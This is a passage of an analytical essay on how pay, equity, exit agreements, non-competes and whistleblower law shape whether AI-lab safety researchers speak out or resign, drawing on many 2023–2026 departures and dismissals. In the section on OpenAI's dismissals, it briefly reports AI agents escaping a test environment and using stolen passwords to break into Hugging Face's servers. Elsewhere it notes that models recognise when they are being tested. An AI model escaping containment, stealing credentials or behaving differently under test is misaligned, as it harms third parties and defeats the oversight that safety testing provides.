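Benton left about twelve weeks before Anthropic's listing. Former employees keep their vested shares and could sell some on the first day of trading, so he would have lost only his unvested shares. Nobody outside the company knows how much those were worth. His case fits equally well with the theory that wealth makes people more independent and the theory that he cared too much to be deterred by the financial loss.

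Benton also writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building, but stay because they believe less conscientious people would replace them. Worried safety staff can therefore stay at a laboratory even when they have no unvested equity, as long as they think they do more good inside.

### Leaving in public

Several people left in February 2026 with public warnings, and Tech Brew (2026) discussed their departures as a trend. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". He said he hoped to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week. In the New York Times, she criticized the company's plans for advertising. CNN (2026) quotes her warning that the technology could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent.

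A better offer is unlikely to explain Sharma's choice, since poetry pays almost nothing. Hitzig objected to how OpenAI makes money, which also affects what its researchers earn. Advertising revenue helps a company afford expensive researchers and raises the value of their shares, including those held by the people who are supposed to study its harmful effects on users.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had been close to the decisions about releasing models. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led transparency work on its safety team. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he helped draft the company's preparedness framework, which sets out its rules for handling severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches.

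Robinson gave his reasons for leaving in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems appear. He thought this approach had served OpenAI well but was no longer safe for more capable models. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

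The departing staffer complained that his colleagues rushed from one launch to the next, but he did not blame them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes him calling them smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". Safety staff on such a schedule can have too little time to follow up an unexpected result, even if they are honest, well paid and numerous.

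OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That same week, it cancelled a model launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The cancellation shows that tests can stop a release, but it doesn't address Robinson's point that the company relies on catching each problem as it comes up.

### Contracts that slow departures

Researchers who resign remain employees until their notice period ends. A non-compete clause then bars them from working for a rival for some time. Almost all such clauses are unenforceable in California, so a safety researcher in San Francisco can usually move from OpenAI to Anthropic without a waiting period. English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business.

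Google DeepMind, based in London, reportedly has non-compete clauses of six to twelve months for some of its staff in Britain and pays them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that people at DeepMind contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

A year on full salary is still expensive for a researcher who would otherwise be earning equity. The hypothetical researcher would lose $1.8 million by going a year without her monthly 1,000 shares. A rival could cover that loss with a larger buy-out award, but her knowledge of the newest models would still be a year out of date when she started.

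The clauses make it harder for a rival to poach a safety team, which helps the employer keep experienced people. They also weaken a researcher's bargaining power, because her threat to join a competitor is less worrying when she can't start for a year. A university or government institute is unlikely to count as a competitor, and a nonprofit evaluator may not either, depending on the wording. The clauses could therefore push a dissatisfied researcher towards these employers, which buy-out awards normally put at a disadvantage.

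Researchers could test this. If non-competes have that effect, safety staff who leave DeepMind's London office should go to evaluators, universities and government more often than those who leave its California offices.

### Pay and its rival explanations

Researchers who leave safety teams have most often blamed a lack of computing power, a loss of influence, or leaders they no longer trusted. Where they go next probably depends on why they left. People who leave for higher pay would probably go to the employer that offers the most, and people who need computing power would probably go to another laboratory, because few other places have enough. Those who lost influence or stopped trusting their leaders might go anywhere they expect to have more influence or better leaders.

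A shortage of computing power explains Leike's departure fairly well. He complained about the shortage, other people confirmed it, and he moved to a company that could provide the computing power. It can't be the main reason Brundage, Benton or Engels left, because they went to organisations with far less computing power.

The evidence for lost influence comes mostly from OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence were "increasingly marginalized" after the company's board fired and quickly reinstated Altman in November 2023. He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over which research on risks the company published. In the New York interviews he described leaders who listened carefully, agreed and then did nothing. This may make it harder for a researcher to stay than an open refusal would, because the researcher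 has no decision to argue against.

Lost influence, scarce computing power and distrust are hard to separate as reasons for leaving. When a company gives a team fewer chips than it promised, the team's members may conclude that their work matters little to the company and stop trusting its leaders. Kahn's sources said the computing problems of Leike's team got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal. Leike's resignation therefore supports all three explanations.

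Benton's reasons fit none of them neatly. He had led a team at the laboratory with the strongest reputation for safety, and he criticized the competition between companies more than he criticized his own employer. The departures to METR suggest that some safety staff now object to the whole industry, whereas in 2024 Leike and Schulman still thought a different laboratory was a good place to work. With so few cases this may not be a trend, and Scandinaro's and Vallone's moves in 2026 are counterexamples.

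Pay is a poor direct explanation for these departures. Few of the people in the table clearly gained financially by leaving, and several must have lost income. The title of a podcast episode from The Verge, *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, goes further. But money can stop being the reason people leave because they already have plenty of it. Robinson had been at OpenAI for 42 months. If his first grant vested monthly over four years, he would have owned seven-eighths of it when he resigned. Brundage and Wu had been there for about six years. People who have stayed this long can afford to act on a disagreement when a recent recruit might not be able to.

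A better test would be whether safety staff who resign in protest tend to leave just after their equity vests, as employees did in the study by Gong and colleagues, or just after the company lets staff sell shares. If so, they have probably been delaying their departures for the money. Only the laboratories have the records needed to check this.

Besides pay, people who leave lose colleagues, status and early knowledge of what is coming, which money from selling shares doesn't replace. After Kokotajlo left OpenAI, a researcher told him he was now nothing and asked who would protect him.

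### The departures nobody explains

Public statements are a biased sample of the reasons safety researchers leave, because those who resign in protest want attention and often get it. A researcher who doubles her pay by moving to a capabilities team has little reason to write about it, and newspapers would be unlikely to cover the move.

Public explanations can give a very biased picture of why safety staff leave. Suppose 30 people leave safety teams in a year, 20 of them for better pay and 10 because they disagree with their employer. If 6 of the 10 explain themselves publicly and none of the 20 do, every public explanation will mention disagreement, although two-thirds of the departures were for better pay. The documented cases therefore show that some safety staff leave for reasons other than pay, but not how many leave for pay.

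Lists of departures also omit people who stayed despite having the same doubts as some of those who resigned. Tech Brew mentions a New Yorker profile in which one such person, an Anthropic researcher, admitted often wondering whether "maybe we should just stop". Comparing people who left with colleagues who shared their doubts but stayed would reveal more about the effect of equity than studying only those who left. If those who stayed had much more unvested equity, that would suggest it kept them from leaving.

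Even staff who explain why they left may not give all their reasons. Few people would publicly admit that a large pay offer had influenced them, and some may have signed agreements that limit what they can say. Those who still own shares in the company also have a financial reason not to criticize it.

Some readers of Robinson's essay were suspicious for the opposite reason. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports a proposal that anyone who claims to have left an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how much they have cashed out. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News mocked people who make enough money from AI and then feel free to criticize it.

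Robinson can be rich and still be right about OpenAI's safeguards. The commenter may even have described something useful, since people who no longer need their employer's money are in a good position to criticize the employer. Disclosure would still help if it covered the equity people gave up as well as what they kept. If a researcher gave up $3 million in unvested shares, her departure shows how much the disagreement mattered to her, which it wouldn't if she had already sold $30 million in shares and lost nothing by leaving.

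## Cases of open disagreement by laboratory staff

### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

The best-known protest by laboratory staff supported their chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Over the weekend employees drafted a letter telling the board to reinstate him and resign. The Japan Times (2023) reports that more than 700 of them had threatened to quit and join Microsoft before he returned, four days after his dismissal. The signatories made up more than 90% of OpenAI's staff of about 770.

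OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake when the board dismissed Altman. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, about three times its valuation earlier that year. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million could expect them to be worth about $3 million, and to sell some of them soon. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and a mass departure could have made the shares worthless. The sale went ahead after Altman came back.

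The threat to leave also carried little financial risk for employees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI within months of ChatGPT's release. Microsoft now offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and its chief technology officer promised to match their pay. The offer resembled a buy-out award for the whole company, though nobody had worked out whether it would cover employees' equity.

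Money is therefore a plausible motive, but there were others. The board gave staff almost no explanation, so many employees had only Altman's side of the story. Colleagues could also see who had signed, and once most of a team had, anyone who hadn't would stand out. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that staff thought they had to choose between his immediate return and the destruction of the company. She added that some feared he would retaliate against people who opposed him.

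Some of the signers were not obvious supporters of Altman. Ilya Sutskever signed, although he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Jan Leike, who quit in protest six months later, publicly called for the board to resign.

Because almost everyone signed, the number of signatures can't show how much the share sale mattered, and there were too few non-signers for a useful comparison of wealth. The order in which people signed would be more informative. If those with the most shares to sell signed first, and recent recruits with nothing vested signed only once the list was long, the financial explanation would look much stronger.

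Intentionally or not, the signers weakened the people at the top who might have backed a worried safety researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the removal of three board members focused on safety "sealed the deal" for him. The Japan Times also carried a report that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn about a powerful discovery. Nobody has published that letter, and The Verge soon quoted a source who denied that the board received it.

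### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, in which they promised never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which at most companies belongs to the employee for good. OpenAI's documents also let it exclude former employees from share sales, so someone could keep their shares but be unable to sell them.

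The agreements removed most of the freedom to speak that researchers normally gain when their shares vest. In the earlier example of the cost of speaking, a researcher with a fully vested grant of $8 million had 15% of her wealth at risk. If she had not yet sold any shares, a threat to cancel them would raise that to 91%.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2023, later wrote that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement only because he would otherwise have lost his vested equity.

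Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its models became more powerful. He did not sign the non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. The New York Times put the equity he expected to lose at about $1.7 million, and he said it was around 85% of his family's net worth. That would have left the family with roughly $300,000.

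His refusal is some of the best evidence that a researcher can be independent without being rich. It is hard to say how unusual he was. Only people who refused to sign could talk about it, so the public heard about the refusals first. Many of those who signed may have had nothing critical to say.

Within a day of the Vox article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in the documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity and carried Altman's signature, though he may have signed them without reading that part. His statement that OpenAI had never used the power offers limited reassurance, because the company would not need to use it if the threat led nearly everyone to sign.

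Less than a week after the first article, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the promise unless the agreement was mutual, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June, after further complaints, the company said it would treat current and former employees alike in share sales. The speed of the change suggests that a company competing for researchers cares a good deal about its reputation among them. But the agreements had been in use for years, and OpenAI changed them only after a journalist obtained the paperwork.

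That August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about the gap between his public comments and reports of how OpenAI treated its staff. They asked what protection the company gave whistleblowers and how it handled conflicts of interest, so they could judge whether the federal government needed to intervene.

Former OpenAI staff have since used their freedom to speak publicly about the company. In April 2025, Fortune reported, twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them comment in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Less than two weeks later, a larger group that included former employees and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell published an open letter opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control. Under the old agreements, any former employee who signed the letter would have risked their shares. OpenAI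 announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in charge, but it had also been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had far more power over the plan than the signatories.

### Warnings from staff in 2024

Kokotajlo and twelve others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. All had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and seven gave their names, as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports. The group argued that with so little government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the laboratories to account, and that confidentiality agreements kept them from doing so.

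VentureBeat reproduced their letter. They wanted companies to make four promises:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

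Six of the eight former employees signed by name, but only one of the five current employees did. He was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he supported the principle and had nothing to warn about at his own employers. All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is what we would expect if people feared losing their jobs or unvested shares.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee led by members of its board. Such a hotline meets part of the second request, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the board itself is the problem.

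Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes the letter as part of a pattern seen at earlier technology companies. A company sets up a team of idealists and gives their work priority for a while, then loses interest as commercial pressure grows. Some of the idealists speak out. The company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer's examples include the artificial intelligence ethics team at Google, where the dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru caused an outcry. If the pattern holds, the people most likely to speak out are those who have already lost their influence, and by then the company has less to lose by ignoring them.

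Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI appeared at about the same time. He had worked on the Superalignment team and was fired in April 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he had sent the board a memo about security after a major incident and received a formal warning for it. Months later he shared a document on safety and security measures with a few outside researchers. He says this was normal at the company, but it led directly to his dismissal. He also says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the memo.

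OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had led to his departure. He has said that he turned down close to $1 million in equity rather than sign the exit agreement. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* describes questions he says he was asked before he was fired, about his team's "loyalty" to the company and what he had done during the fight over Altman. If he remembers these correctly, the company cared about more than one document, but there is no public record of the interviews.

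### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. This is capability research, so he was not on a safety team. He had done capability research for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry.

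He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests. He left two months before that and got none. The size of his grant is not public. On a four-year schedule, an eighth of the grant vests after six months. If his grant was like the $2.4 million one of the hypothetical researcher in the first section, he could have had $300,000 in shares by staying, and more if the price rose at the coming stock listing.

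Leaving early made Coxon more believable. People often suspect that researchers who warn that AI could kill everyone are advertising, since a product that dangerous must also be very powerful. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

He kept equity in OpenAI, but he criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, which could only lower the value of those shares. The equity would have been a reason for doubt if he had criticised only Anthropic. It may also have made it easier for him to leave. Before joining Anthropic he had spent more than two and a half years in the industry, long enough for well over half of an ordinary four-year grant to vest. His case therefore fits two of the earlier theories, because he gave up unvested shares on principle and was probably already rich enough to afford it.

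The researcher who resigned from Anthropic was milder in his criticism than the headlines suggested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger well but were caught in a race because they trusted no other company to get there first. He considered the safety work at both companies too weak for the pressure it was under, though Stanciuc points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems.

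Coxon also told Mills that he had not yet seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he worried that racing would eventually force it to. He also worried that models now routinely recognize when they are being tested, which makes the tests less trustworthy. He was giving his judgment of where the industry was going, without revealing any secrets, and he could have done so as an employee, as two of his colleagues promptly did.

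Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees were more worried. Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity.

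Hubinger and Marks presumably both owned a lot of Anthropic equity, and the company was then hoping to go public as early as October at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Their posts are good evidence that senior safety staff there can say alarming things in public and keep their jobs, though it is less clear how far that freedom goes. Anthropic's leaders have talked about extinction for years, so the two men were repeating something close to company doctrine, although the admission that there is no plan must have been less welcome. Neither published a test result or called for Anthropic to cancel a particular model. An employee who did either just before a launch would test the company's tolerance much better.

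### Shaya Zarkesh on motivated reasoning

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), another former Anthropic employee, describes a form of pressure that has little to do with shares. He writes that he left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He had joined in October 2024 to research models that operate computers, and later led a team that built infrastructure for other researchers. Like Coxon, he was not on a safety team. After leaving, he spent three months talking to people at other laboratories, in AI safety and in the press.

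Zarkesh starts from Anthropic's reason for existing, which is that the world is safer if careful people build the most powerful AI. Staff who believe this have an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, and so to accept compromises that might otherwise trouble them. They also have a reason to think badly of competitors, because the case for racing against OpenAI weakens if OpenAI looks trustworthy. He thinks this affects individuals as well as the company, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. He writes that he did not see how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left.

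A safety researcher who thinks her employer is the world's best hope has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favorably, since a delay would help a laboratory she trusts less. This resembles the bias of the people who played auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, but the incentive is moral instead of financial. Giving up more pay for the mission would not protect her from this bias, and may even be a warning sign if the people who give up the most are also the ones who believe most strongly in the company.

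Zarkesh's letter is one person's account of his own thinking, and leaving can bias people too. Someone who has left a well-paid job has a strong motive to conclude that leaving was right. His letter is more persuasive because he praises Anthropic for letting in outside evaluators, delaying the training of its next model and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety.

Money must have been relevant in his case. If he had an ordinary four-year grant, nearly half of it would have vested during his 22 months at the company. He published the letter a week after the listing, when the lock-up still kept former employees from selling most of their shares, so any harm he did to the share price would have cost him money too. The equity did not keep him quiet, though it may have made it easier to spend three months without a job.

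If people recognize their bias only after they leave, asking current safety staff whether they feel independent will not reveal much. A laboratory could instead have someone with no stake in its success review the same test results as its safety staff, or ask former employees to review decisions they took part in.

### What scarcity can buy

The superstar effect should give the most sought-after researchers influence beyond their pay, because employers competing for them also have to avoid annoying them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a small group of elite researchers has this influence and clashes openly with their companies' strategy. They can post about the AI race more or less as they please, and some also have favourable vesting schedules. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if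 they want to keep such people.

In Curi's most specific example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that campaigns for the AI industry, after some researchers had openly criticised it. Researchers and other employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company had recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

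OpenAI disputes part of this. A spokesperson told Curi that staff debate policy a lot, but that the company's positions depend on what its technology can do and how fast it is improving. Sources close to the companies gave Curi another explanation, that executives saw regulation coming and decided to shape it. All these people have reasons to favor their own version. Researchers like to feel influential, and a company would rather not admit that its employees set its policy. A source close to the Trump administration, who complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, was annoyed with the company at the time.

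The donation is probably the best evidence, because the staff complained publicly and got exactly the change they wanted. The change was also cheap. $25 million is a tenth of Matt Deitke's reported package, so giving up the donation would make financial sense if it kept even one researcher of that standing. Delaying a model costs more. In the earlier example, where a model earns $50 million a week, a two-week delay costs four times as much as the donation. Researchers may therefore be able to use their scarcity to win a better political stance more easily than a later launch.

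Staff have a different kind of power when they act together. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the US Department of War. Reece (2026) quotes their view that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The same reasoning applies within a laboratory, where a researcher who doesn't know that forty colleagues share her doubts will think she would be speaking alone.

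According to Curi, more than 1,000 laboratory employees signed a petition on "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety research can keep up. Nolan reports more than 1,300 signatures on a July 2026 letter that seems to be the same petition, and says the signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The signers called for tools that could deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Signing was fairly safe because no company could easily fire that many people.

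The signers were still a minority, though others may have shared their view. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had more than 11,000 employees in March, so the signers made up at most about an eighth of the industry's staff, whereas more than nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff signed in 2023. The difference may reflect circumstances more than courage. In 2023 everyone worked at one company, the crisis lasted a few days, and the demand was for one man's return. The 2026 signers also ran less risk of contradicting their employers than it may seem, since several laboratories have publicly said they favour pacing. It would have been harder to sign a petition against a planned stock-market listing.

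### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen passwords to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

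Curi dates the dismissals to Thursday 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them. The researchers posted an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI responded publicly the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it had parted with them "last week", which is consistent with Curi's date.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. In its first statement, it said an investigation had confirmed this (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI later called it a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking out. Forlini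 (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI also sent staff an internal memo. The company has not said publicly what the material was.

The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He replied that talking to METR was his job, and says he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

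Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) cites a report that the three fired researchers addressed a letter to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies. Much of the letter concerned the staff still at OpenAI. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to do things that had been a normal part of the job.

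Both accounts could be largely true. The three may have broken a rule about documents while trying to help an investigation, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more readily because they had caused it trouble. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, whether METR was entitled to it, and how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by staff who were not critics. The comparison with other staff would be the most useful, but only OpenAI has the records.

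All three had been outspoken in September. Balesni wrote that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone. Wang called the race towards self-improving AI extremely dangerous. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. He lost his job less than three weeks later. Tech Times UK found no reporting that connects their posts with the dismissals, and they would be odd people to single out for their posts, since many other employees had said much the same.

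The stated offence in the dismissals, as in Aschenbrenner's, was sharing information with outsiders. Staff at these companies seem fairly safe when they voice opinions. Hubinger could say that his employer had no plan to prevent extinction, and Korbak could say that he disliked what his employer was doing. Sharing details is much riskier, and safety staff have more details to share than most people. A tester who says publicly that she is worried gives outsiders little to act on, but if she says which test the model failed and how badly, she has probably disclosed confidential information.

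This also matters for outside evaluators such as METR, which depend on laboratory employees to answer their questions frankly. Staff who are unsure how much they can say will tend to say less, and an evaluator may not notice what it has missed. OpenAI could reduce this effect without reopening the three cases by writing down exactly what its staff may tell an evaluator.

How much money the three lost is not public. Under the policy OpenAI adopted in 2024, they should have kept their vested shares and lost their unvested ones, but they still depend on the company to arrange sales.

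### Protection for ordinary safety staff

Scarcity protects a researcher when losing that particular person would hurt the company. Curi's rebels are people rivals would pay hundreds of millions of dollars to hire, and few safety researchers are in that position. OpenAI evidently thought it could manage without three of its roughly 200 safety staff.

Safety researchers with strong technical records can probably find another job in the field quickly. Speed matters most to those working in the United States on employer-sponsored H-1B visas, who usually have at most 60 days after dismissal to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Holding unsold equity does not extend that period.

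Less famous staff can also be rich on paper and short of cash. Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months as a researcher because he thought AI companies were greatly overvalued. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ho holds $700,000 of OpenAI equity that he cannot sell. He has said publicly that his own shares are overpriced, a clear case of speaking against his financial interest. But his criticism was about valuation rather than safety, and he had already left. A safety researcher still at the company, with the same equity and a family to support, might well wait until after the next share sale to disagree openly.

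Ordinary staff gain something from the bidding for top researchers. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was abolishing its vesting cliff for new employees, partly so that they could take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first shares. The company was competing with xAI and others for recruits, and the change also applied to safety staff. Under those terms, someone who resigned after four months, as Coxon did from Anthropic, would leave with four months' worth of shares. New employees who speak up in their first months therefore no longer risk losing all their shares, though they still risk losing the unvested part of the grant.

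The other protection for ordinary staff is to act together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 and the petitioners did in 2026. This works for demands that many people share. It works less well for a single worrying test result, which perhaps only a few people understand and fewer find alarming, because the model may already be on sale before those who are alarmed can persuade enough colleagues.

Public cases of disagreement don't show how often staff keep quiet about their concerns. A survey could measure this if staff trusted it. One way to earn that trust is a list experiment, in which nobody has to say directly whether they have kept quiet. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked on a weekend this month", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I have held back a safety concern because I feared the consequences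 for myself." If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.1, about 20% of staff have held back a concern for that reason.

However, the method needs many respondents. With 1,000 in each group, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, assuming a typical answer differs from the average by one. Even if all 373 safety staff in Parmy Olson's count took part, it would be about 20 points, too wide to distinguish a rare problem from a common one. An ordinary anonymous questionnaire would be more precise, provided an outside body ran it and the laboratories never saw individual answers. It should also ask about unvested equity, visa status and outside job offers, to find out whether the people who stay silent have the most to lose.

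## Rules and contracts meant to protect safety staff and outside evaluators

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to stop bank traders from influencing the pay of the staff who check them. A risk manager whose bonus depends on a trading desk's profits loses money by objecting to a profitable trade. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published principles and standards on bank pay. Under these principles and standards, banks should set the pay of risk and compliance staff independently of the business they oversee, judge their performance mainly by the goals of their own function, and pay enough to attract qualified people.

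The European Union has made similar rules binding on banks. A committee of the board directly oversees the pay of a bank's most senior risk and compliance officers, and under European Banking Authority guidelines, most of their pay should be fixed.

These rules make a risk officer independent of the trading desk, but not of the bank. Senior staff at large European banks must usually take at least half of any bonus in shares or similar instruments, and receive at least 40% of the bonus gradually over four years or more. Regulators wanted people who take risks to lose money if the risks go wrong later. But the delay also means that a risk officer, whose job is to object, can lose whatever the bank has not yet paid her.

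### A bank rule for safety researchers

Suppose a laboratory applied the European rules to the hypothetical safety researcher, who joined on $400,000 in salary, a $60,000 bonus and $600,000 a year in shares. A board committee would oversee her bonus and new share grants, so a research director whose launch she had delayed could not cut them. The committee would judge her by the quality of her tests, not by launch dates. But she would still own shares that gain value when a model sells well. A bank's risk officer can own shares in the bank and still be independent of the business being checked, because the bank has many others. The safety researcher's shares would tie her to what she checks, because models are a frontier laboratory's main business.

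A laboratory would have to pay its safety researchers in cash instead of shares to break the link between their findings and their wealth. For a team of 200, replacing $600,000 of shares per person each year would cost $120 million a year. Anthropic's compensation expense is running at nearly $7 billion a year, so a large laboratory could afford this, though a start-up short of cash might not be able to.

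The usual objection to denying safety staff equity is that their pay would fall further behind that of capability researchers, and strong researchers who care about both safety and money would choose capability research. If the share price triples, as in the first section's example, the safety researcher earns $1.06 million in the third year, while a colleague who took the same package in shares earns $2.26 million. In the earlier model of who accepts a safety job, nobody would take the job with a gap of $1.2 million.

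The objection is weaker once she has the job. A capabilities team that wanted to hire her in the third year would normally give her a new grant at the current share price, so it might offer her $1.06 million too. Her colleague's windfall may annoy her, but she can't get it by transferring. The gap matters most when people are first choosing a job and expect the share price to rise sharply. A laboratory could offer those applicants extra cash, or put part of their pay into a fund that tracks the whole stock market. Neither would match the gains from shares in a very successful laboratory, so the laboratory would probably still lose some applicants.

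Evidence from banks gives only modest support to the idea of protecting safety staff's independence by paying them in cash. Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found in "Compensation Regulation in Banking" (2023) that after the EU capped bonuses, banks raised executives' fixed pay to make up for it and did not appear to take less risk. This suggests that employers can keep total pay up when a rule changes its form, but that the change may not affect what a company does. In Ellul and Yerramilli's study, banks with strong, well-paid risk officers did better in the crisis, but those officers also had more authority. Paying safety staff in cash also doesn't protect them from being fired, or stop a tester from wanting her own company to win.

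### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some AI company employees less likely to lose their jobs for speaking up. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most safety staff, but it leaves out most capability researchers, such as Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic.

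The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- that the company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by misleading the public about its safety practices

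A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This makes it harder for an employer to invent a reason for firing someone just before her shares vest. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award her legal fees if she wins. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems, with monthly updates on any investigation.

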